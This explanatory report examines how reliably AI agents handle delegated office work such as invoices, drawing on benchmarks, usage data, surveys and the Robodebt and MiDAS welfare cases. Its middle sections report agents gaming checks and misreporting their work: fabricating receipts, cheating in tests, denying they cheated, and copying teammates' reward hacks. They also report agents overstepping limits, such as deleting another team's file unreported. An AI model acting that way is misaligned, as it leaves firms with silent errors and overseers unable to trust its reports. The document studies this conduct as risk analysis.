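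Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times under identical conditions. They also gave the agents five reworded versions of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended work, a recent agent's confidence may therefore roughly match its overall success rate without showing which attempts failed. This may be because better models no longer make the obvious mistakes, and the ones they still make are harder to spot. The airline result is encouraging for firms with structured work such as invoices,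 though 26 tasks is a small sample for judging how well an agent detects its own rare failures.

The agents rated their confidence only after they had finished. That would be soon enough for an invoice agent that prepares a payment for later release, but too late for one that has already sent the money. The experiment also didn't let agents stop and ask, so it measured whether they had the information to escalate well, not whether they would have done so.

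Consistency stayed low in all the models. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. The score rewards an agent for failing every time because a firm can plan around a failure that it can predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but to take them in a different order, which would make their work harder to audit.

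Most of the models handled injected faults and changed data formats well, but many were more sensitive to instructions reworded without a change in meaning. A firm that tests an agent on carefully written requests may therefore get worse results when its staff write their own.

Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also what an accounts department would worry about most.

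Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which capability rose rapidly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. An AI model judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it may have made mistakes. Where they could, they turned off a setting that makes models' answers vary. Firms sometimes need that variation to get the best performance, so agents in use could be less consistent than the ones tested.

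When Rabanser and colleagues included the faulty airline tasks, the agents looked more overconfident because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong. A firm that tests an agent against its clerks' past decisions could have the same problem. In the insurance office that Wenger studied, for example, an agent that entered the true location of a treatment would sometimes have disagreed with the database.

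### Success on every attempt

If each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8). An agent with the same average that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of its tasks.

Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on software tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, it would succeed six times out of six on about 34% of all the tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task,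 the figure would be under 2%.

Whether an agent would succeed again on the same invoice affects what a firm can learn from a trial, even though the firm normally processes each invoice only once. If the agent always fails on foreign-currency invoices, a trial will reveal this and the firm can keep those invoices with a clerk. If the agent fails at random, the firm has no rule for telling in advance which invoices it will get wrong.

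Running an agent twice catches random failures more easily than consistent ones. Suppose an agent always gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong and has an even chance of getting each of another 100 wrong, so a single run produces about 100 errors. Suppose also that it makes the same mistake each time it fails on a given invoice. If the firm runs the agent twice on every invoice and escalates those where the two answers differ, it will escalate about 50 invoices, and about 75 of the remaining 950 will be wrong. The second run catches about half of the random errors and none of the 50 consistent ones. A firm may therefore need to identify in advance the invoices the agent consistently gets wrong and use escalation for the rest.

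### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. An agent with a 27-hour horizon can do impressive work, but few firms would let an agent pay invoices if it succeeded only half the time.

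The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. METR gets both figures from one curve, which relates an agent's success rate to the logarithm of how long people take. From GPT-5's two figures, the horizon at any success rate q is

h × ((1 − q)/q)^1.23,

where h is the 50% horizon. The table extends this curve to higher success rates, and shows what it would imply for a 27-hour model if its success fell off with task length in the same way.

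| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

The bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If so, the 99% horizon would also double every few months, and a six-minute horizon could grow to an hour in about a year.

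The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Most office cases probably fall in this range, so the time a clerk needs for an invoice is little help in predicting whether an agent will get it right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

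METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, because they are self-contained and have clear goals and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

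Data from inside AI companies also suggest that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR horizons, the length of task an agent can complete, at 80% success and compared them with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and some real assignments may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, success on METR's four-hour tasks doesn't show that an agent will handle a firm's own four-hour jobs.

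### Whether better agents will need to ask

While agents still make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They made this point in reply to the objection that a capable enough agent would not need good calibration or consistency. They accept the objection only for a perfect agent, which would always be consistent and would be right to be certain.

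The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a firm can tolerate some errors. If an agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and each error costs $1,000, the expected loss is $5 per invoice. The agent saves $8 per invoice, so the firm can let it pay them all without asking anyone. As agents improve, the savings should exceed the expected loss on more tasks. But if each error costs $20,000, the agent would have to get fewer than 1 invoice in 2,500 wrong for the savings to exceed the loss.

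Greater capability also can't supply information that nobody has recorded. If the warehouse forgot to log a delivery, even a very capable agent can't tell from the accounts system whether the goods arrived, so it has to ask someone. A more capable agent should be better at recognising this, but it could also be better at coming up with a plausible reason to pay.

### False reports of success

Escalation also fails if an agent detects that it hasn't handled a case properly but reports success anyway. Suppose a firm tells an agent to clear every unmatched invoice, and the agent creates the missing goods receipts itself. The invoices, purchase orders and receipts will then agree, the exception rate will fall, and the firm will have no reason to recheck the invoices.

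Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

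The scenarios presumably give agents an opportunity to cheat, so rates in everyday office work could be much lower. But even at a rate of 0.8%, if each false success cost $1,000 and nobody caught any, the expected loss would be $8 per invoice, which would cancel the whole saving from using the agent. Because the rates vary so widely between models, a firm's choice of model could also affect its silent errors more than its choice of tasks.

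Cheating can also make an agent's test scores misleading. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the testing system's own files. Adding a few sentences that told the models not to cheat, listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. These results may not carry over to very different work such as accounting, because a model may treat a hacking contest as an invitation to break rules.

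Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked. An agent's stated confidence is useful for finding honest mistakes, but the firm needs other evidence, such as a call to the warehouse, to find false reports.

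A second agent may not provide independent evidence either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

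If the same thing happens in offices, a trial of one agent working alone will underestimate how often a group of agents that share a record of past cases will cheat. Two agents that check each other's invoices could also both accept a shortcut that either would have avoided alone. In the inequality for safe delegation, the chance of an error would rise and the chance of catching it would fall. A firm could reduce this risk by hiding earlier agents' work from the checking agent.

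### Testing with planted exceptions

Most of these tests measure whether an agent finishes a task, and few of the tasks resemble processing an invoice with a missing receipt. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 kinds of exception that agents can meet, including unavailable tools, outdated memory, missing information and ambiguous goals, but it didn't measure how often agents notice each kind. It also found that existing systems gave agents little support for escalating a problem in an orderly way when a first fix failed.

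Some kinds of cases that agents cannot handle should be much easier for them to notice than others. An unavailable tool usually returns an error message, just as letters in a number field stopped KAS Bank's robots. An ambiguous instruction produces no such message, and Zhou and colleagues describe agents that respond to one with a coherent plan for something the user didn't want. Most of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were the kind that produces an error message, so the good results on them are weak evidence that an agent will notice an invoice that looks normal but needs an extra approval.

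*AppSci-Bench* comes closer to testing this, because its invoice agents must find types of fault that don't appear in the sample material. A firm can also build a test from its own records. It could take 1,000 old invoices whose correct treatment it knows and plant exceptions in 100 of them, for instance by removing a receipt, duplicating a bill or changing a supplier's approval status. It would then count how many of the 100 the agent mishandled without asking. It should also count how many ordinary invoices the agent escalated, since an agent that asked about everything would make no errors without asking but would save no work. Measuring how often an agent asks in real use can't replace this test, because the agent may be asking about the wrong cases.

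If the agent silently mishandled 8 of the 100 planted exceptions, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. If the firm had planted ten exceptions of each of ten types, it would know even less about each type. It would also have to estimate how often each type occurs in its real invoices, which brings back part of the forecasting problem that escalation was supposed to avoid.

A planted test covers only the exceptions its designer knows about. A tester using the outdated procedure in the *TRACE* example would have marked the agent's handling of the $45,000 invoice as correct.

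## Records and surveys of agents in use

Agents in everyday use meet exceptions that test designers did not think to include. Records of this use can show how much freedom people give agents and which problems occur often enough to annoy them. The records are less useful for judging whether that freedom was wise, because they seldom include the right answer.

### What programmers let an agent do alone

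The largest record comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One was Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could examine these actions only one at a time.

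Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in if something looks wrong.

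This is plausible, but the experienced users were an unusual group. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have given up long before that. Some of the rise could therefore be due to those people leaving rather than to the remaining users learning.

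A rise in automatic approval doesn't show that the approved work was correct. The closest measure of results comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released new models in those months, so the staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

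Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. A firm that relies on escalation would want this pattern, though Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before acting in only 11%. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. The agent should presumably have asked in at least some of those cases.

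Among the customer-built agents, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But firms hand over whole tasks, and a task can take many actions. If each of 50 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

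A Claude model made all these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They also couldn't tell whether some actions were simulated, or whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff will supervise an agent most closely on the hardest tasks.

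These data cover one company's products and mostly software work. Programming accounts for nearly all the activity in the Claude Code data and almost half of the customer-built agents' actions, and no other field makes up more than a few percent. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and undo its changes, so in the inequality for safe delegation they have a high chance of catching errors and a low loss from those they miss, unlike a clerk who automatically approves payments.

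### Workflows that people publish

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked at a wider range of office work in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. They studied n8n, a tool for automating a process by connecting steps in a diagram. Users publish templates for others to copy, and the study covered 6,003 that included a language model. They traced each path from the model's output towards actions in outside services, such as sending an email.

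| What stands between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks or other logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| The model's output reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the analysis could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Leaving out the last two rows raises the share with a human step only to 3.9%. This count could be too high, because Tang and colleagues counted a template as having a human step if any one path had it, even if other paths went straight to an action. It could also be too low, because they accepted only explicit signs of approval and may have missed people who review the output in some other way.

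The 2.78% figure is still poor evidence of how often firms let agents act without approval. Many templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and companies keep most of their working systems private. Someone writing a template doesn't know who approves payments at the firms that will use it, and may leave those firms to add that step. The study also counts each template once, whether thousands of firms use it or none do. Templates also contain no record of what happens when they run. An approval step might rarely be triggered, or the approver might click "yes" every time.

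The templates' error settings are more worrying, because a firm that copies a template may never look at them. Tang and colleagues found built-in error handling in 1,829 templates, but could link it to the model's output in only 684, or 11% of all the templates studied. The most common settings let the process continue after an error, retry the failed step, or pass on a result even when the usual data is missing. Of 5,383 places with error handling, only 111 had a step that stops the process and reports an error. If a process continues when a field is missing, a problem that would have been flagged can become an error that no one notices.

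In one of the templates, a user uploads an invoice to the messaging service Slack, software converts it to text, and a Claude model extracts the supplier and the amounts. The process then checks for duplicates, compares the result with past records, and sends ambiguous cases to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid or archive it. These checks catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data, but don't fully compare the extracted figures with the original. If the model misreads $1,900 as $1,400 on an otherwise ordinary invoice, the wrong amount could go into the database without anyone seeing it.

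### What users complain about

Users' complaints can show how agents fail in use, which templates can't. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected or wanted. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, which the researchers arranged in seven groups.

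| Group | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 1,778 | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Reporting an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 1,037 | 15.7% | Acting on work outside the task |
| Social norms | 449 | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should |
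| Exposing information | 163 | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 127 | 1.9% | Passing a check without meeting its purpose |

Within the authority group, users reported 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 of an agent asking when it should have continued. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so these counts don't prove that agents ask too rarely.

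None of these figures is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the users delegated. The count also excludes failures due to lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. When people checked a sample, the language model's labels were usually right, but the model had missed about a third of the failures.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios about five of the categories, said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Of the 17 people asked about agents giving in to a user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, compared with 4 of 17 for deceptive optimisation and 5 of 17 for an agent bypassing a security control. The last two may be rarer, or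 they may happen where users don't see them.

The survey also suggests that firms may get a misleading list of problems if they simply ask staff what goes wrong with an agent. Before reading any scenarios, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories of failure, but after participants read the scenarios, at least one person recognised each of the 23. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted did not correlate with how many said they had experienced it.

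### Where firms say they draw the line

Studies of agents running inside firms are scarcer. In 2025 a team led by Melissa Pan surveyed 306 practitioners who worked with agents and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of the agents already in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These figures suggest that firms at the time gave working agents far less freedom than the n8n templates would. Agents have since become much more capable, so firms may now allow them longer runs.

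More recent evidence comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which conducts a quarterly survey of executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In its October survey of technology companies, 67% had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not make decisions alone, up from 22% a quarter earlier (Blake, 2026, *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*).

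Across all industries, the change was much smaller. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) put the share at 43% in March, and KPMG reported 49% in September. If both surveys had about 200 respondents, as the one in between did, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Chance can't explain the jump among technology companies. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) had 100 respondents in the second quarter. With 100 people in each survey, a rise of 45 points is about seven times its standard error. But some of the rise may come from a change in who answered or how they understood the question. The starting figure looks odd, since it implies that technology companies, which use agents heavily, were half as likely to have barred any uses as large companies in general had been in March. The technology panel's answers to other questions have also moved quickly.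 Between the first and second quarters, the share who said access to cheaper models influenced their strategy rose by 40 points, to 90%.

If the jump is real, nearly half of these companies barred some uses of agents within three months. They can't have based those limits on much evidence about their agents' mistakes, because rare silent errors take longer than that to surface. They probably chose which uses to bar by imagining what could go badly wrong, which is a reasonable way to judge the loss from an error but not how often errors happen or who would catch them. If the jump is mostly an artefact of the survey, it is weak evidence that firms have rules at all. In either case, firms haven't settled which tasks are safe to hand over, and a firm that copies its competitors' rules may be copying a recent guess.

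The question also doesn't measure whether a company's rules are good. A company whose only rule is that agents can't fire people would count as having drawn a line.

Many firms leave part of the decision about which tasks are safe to delegate until after the agent has produced something. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 204 leaders what leads their company to override an AI's output. The most common answer, at 47%, was a conflict with the law or regulations, followed by low confidence or quality scores at 43%. A third said that people override outputs case by case, without formal criteria. This could be sensible if those people have good judgment, but such a company would find it hard to learn from its overrides which tasks are safe to delegate.

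Executives' confidence is a poor guide to how well their firms have worked out which tasks are safe to hand to agents. In September, 73% of the leaders in KPMG's survey were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. The same month, EY (2026), which like KPMG sells advice on this subject, concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their autonomous systems.

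### Whether a reviewer will catch the mistake

If people reviewed agents' work well enough, a firm's mistakes about which tasks are safe to hand over might not matter much. In March, 57% of the leaders in KPMG's survey planned to have a person validate agents' outputs without overseeing each action. In the second quarter, this was still the most popular way to manage the risk, at 52%.

The table shows how good the reviewers need to be in the earlier example, where the two managers expected an error rate of 0.5% but the true rate was 2.5%. It uses the same $8 saving, $1 check and $1,000 loss per uncaught error.

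| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Gain per invoice the manager expects | Actual gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6.50 | $4.50 |
| 70% | $5.50 | −$0.50 |
| 50% | $4.50 | −$5.50 |

A very good reviewer makes the manager's mistake fairly harmless, because the firm still gains from using the agent, but the reviewer must catch at least 72% of errors.

Reviewers can catch only the problems visible in what they check. For the $45,000 consulting invoice in *TRACE*, a reviewer who checked the agent's outputs but not its actions would see a draft payment with matching amounts and no sign that procurement still had to approve it.

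Even with all the information, people often go along with a wrong automated suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could see the whole image and were free to ignore the suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Clerks may do better than this on simple errors, since checking whether two amounts match is easier than reading a mammogram, but they may not on an invoice that needs interpretation.

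People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The last column of the table applies the volunteers' miss rates to 1,000 cases.

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If clerks reviewed invoices in the same way, an agent that improved from 10% wrong to 1% wrong would make 90% fewer errors, but the number that got through would fall by only 81%, because the clerks would catch a smaller share. The better agent would still be much safer. However, a firm that measures its reviewers during a trial, when errors are common, might assume they will catch the same share later and give the agent work too high-stakes for them to safeguard.

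Volume adds to the problem. If a clerk's time costs 60 cents a minute, a $1 check lasts 100 seconds. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 invoices a day and the firm has one clerk to review them in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, she has 29 seconds for each, so she can either skim them all or check about 290 properly and let the rest through. Programmers seem to respond to the same pressure by approving automatically. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to stay alert for a rare event.

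Many firms doubt that their staff are ready to oversee agents. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as knowing when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents. The figure was 67% among technology companies, which have more experience with agents.

Practice on frequent errors can help people catch rare ones. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them how they had done. The searchers then missed fewer targets when these became rare again. Airports similarly insert fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray images. A firm that plants known errors to measure how well its clerks check work could also tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

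Another approach is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that interfaces of this kind, including one that had people decide first, reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations of its answers did. Participants liked these interfaces less. They would also take a lot of time to use on every invoice, because a clerk who works out the right payment herself has already done the work the agent was supposed to save her. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection watched most of the agent's actions, and the work took several times longer than doing it by hand.

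## Cases in which work was wrongly treated as rule-following

If neither the agent nor a reviewer catches the errors from a bad delegation, they may continue until the people they harm complain. The best-documented examples come from Michigan and Australia, where governments automated decisions about welfare payments. Neither government used a modern AI agent. Michigan's software followed decision trees, and the core of Australia's system was a simple division. But officials in both places faced the choice that firms now face with agents, and they decided that software could do the job because the job seemed to consist of applying a rule. Official inquiries and court cases later established what the job actually involved, which rarely happens when a company makes the same mistake.

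### A year's income divided by 26

Australians on unemployment or student payments report their earnings every fortnight, and the government reduces that fortnight's payment if they earned too much. Employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. If the two records disagree, the government may have paid the person too much. In his report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) wrote that comparing the records produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The Department of Human Services ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000.

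Compliance officers used to check a person's file, contact the person, and if necessary make the employer supply more detailed pay records. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the report of a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, describes the scheme, later known in Australia as Robodebt, that replaced this work. The department asked people to explain online any discrepancy between the income they had reported and their employer's total. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year, and calculated a debt from the average.

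Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job, claims unemployment payments for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly reports no income. Under the current income test for a single person, published by Services Australia, the first A$150 of fortnightly income doesn't reduce the payment. Each dollar from A$150 to A$256 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduces it by 60 cents. She had no income while claiming, so she owes nothing.

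Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and the income test then gives an overpayment of

0.5 × (256 − 150) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 256) = A$499.40 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$6,492.20, and the 10% penalty that the scheme often added would bring it to A$7,141.42. The tax record and the arithmetic are accurate, but the debt is false because she didn't earn A$1,000 in any fortnight when she was claiming. The thresholds were different in the Robodebt years, but averaging produced false debts in the same way.

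Averaging gives the right answer for some people and errs in the other direction for others.

| Earnings during the year | Correct reduction in payments | Reduction calculated by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing while claiming | A$0 | A$6,492 |
| A$1,000 every fortnight, claiming all year | A$12,984 | A$12,984 |
| A$300 every second fortnight, claiming all year | A$1,032 | A$0 |

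If the person in the last row had hidden her earnings, averaging would have missed a real debt. Glenn found that averaging had favoured some people, and that the department had never modelled how often averaging overstated debts or by how much.

Few people on these payments had the steady earnings that might have made the rule tolerable. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year, and below 3% among young people. The government already held the data and could have done the same analysis before the launch.

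Compliance officers had also used averaging, which may have made it look like an ordinary step in the procedure. But they used it in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average matched her actual earnings. They were judging whether an annual total was good enough evidence about particular fortnights. When the department automated the calculation, it dropped that judgment.

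### What a missing reply means

The department described averaging as a last resort for people who hadn't supplied better information. But in its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people thought their dealings with the welfare office had ended years before. By late January 2017, according to the Royal Commission, 76% of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging.

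Suppose 1,000 people are sent a letter and half of them owe money. If 60% of each half fail to reply, 300 of the 600 who don't reply owe money, the same proportion as in the whole group, so a missing reply is no evidence of a debt. It might be weak evidence if people who owe money are more likely to avoid the letter, but a caseworker would still want to know whether it had arrived.

Replying didn't always help either. Glenn described a casual security guard who confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct. The department billed him A$3,777.43, then cut the debt to zero after he gave more detail about his employment. A woman had left her job in November, but her employer's record covered the whole year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 also fell to zero.

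Even so, Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. That is defensible if accuracy means that the system applied its rules correctly to its data, but not if it means that people owed the money. A firm that tests an agent against its written procedure could likewise mistake following the procedure for getting the right result.

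Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people who were sent a letter turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the old process. But the two figures aren't comparable, because officers had investigated the other 80% or so under the old process, while under Robodebt that group included people who had never seen the letter or couldn't find a payslip from five years earlier.

Robodebt involved deception as well as a mistake about which work follows rules. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which based payments on what people earned in each fortnight. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department's staff while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally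 misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution. The deception helps explain how the scheme won approval and why it lasted, but averaging would have produced false debts anyway.

An AI agent that could read payslips and write to employers might have done much of the compliance officers' work. But it would have needed permission, and to save money, the department had stopped asking employers for information. With only the annual totals, even an excellent agent couldn't have worked out what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and at best could have refused to guess.

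### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it launched in October 2013. A federal court opinion published by vLex describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a worker's pay over a three-month quarter and assigned the average to every week. Someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter would appear to have been working while she claimed benefits.

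MiDAS also decided whether claimants had committed fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software automatically flagged a claim, generated a questionnaire and used logic trees to reach a decision. The system could then collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. The software found fraud if a claimant failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to a later appeals court opinion on FindLaw.

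The agency had combined the question of whether a claimant had been overpaid with the question of whether she had meant to deceive the agency. Overpayment is mostly a calculation if the weekly wages are known, but a missing questionnaire is poor evidence that she meant to deceive.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases that claimants hadn't appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

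| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures mean the state reversed about 70% of the findings. The better-known 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

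In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had received too much money but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore often right about overpayment, the part of the job closest to rule-following. The agency might have avoided much of the harm by letting the software flag possible overpayments while people decided whether there was fraud.

That division of work alone would not have been enough, because staff also relied on averaged wages, which do not show which weeks someone worked. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported interim results for cases with some staff involvement, in which averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals.

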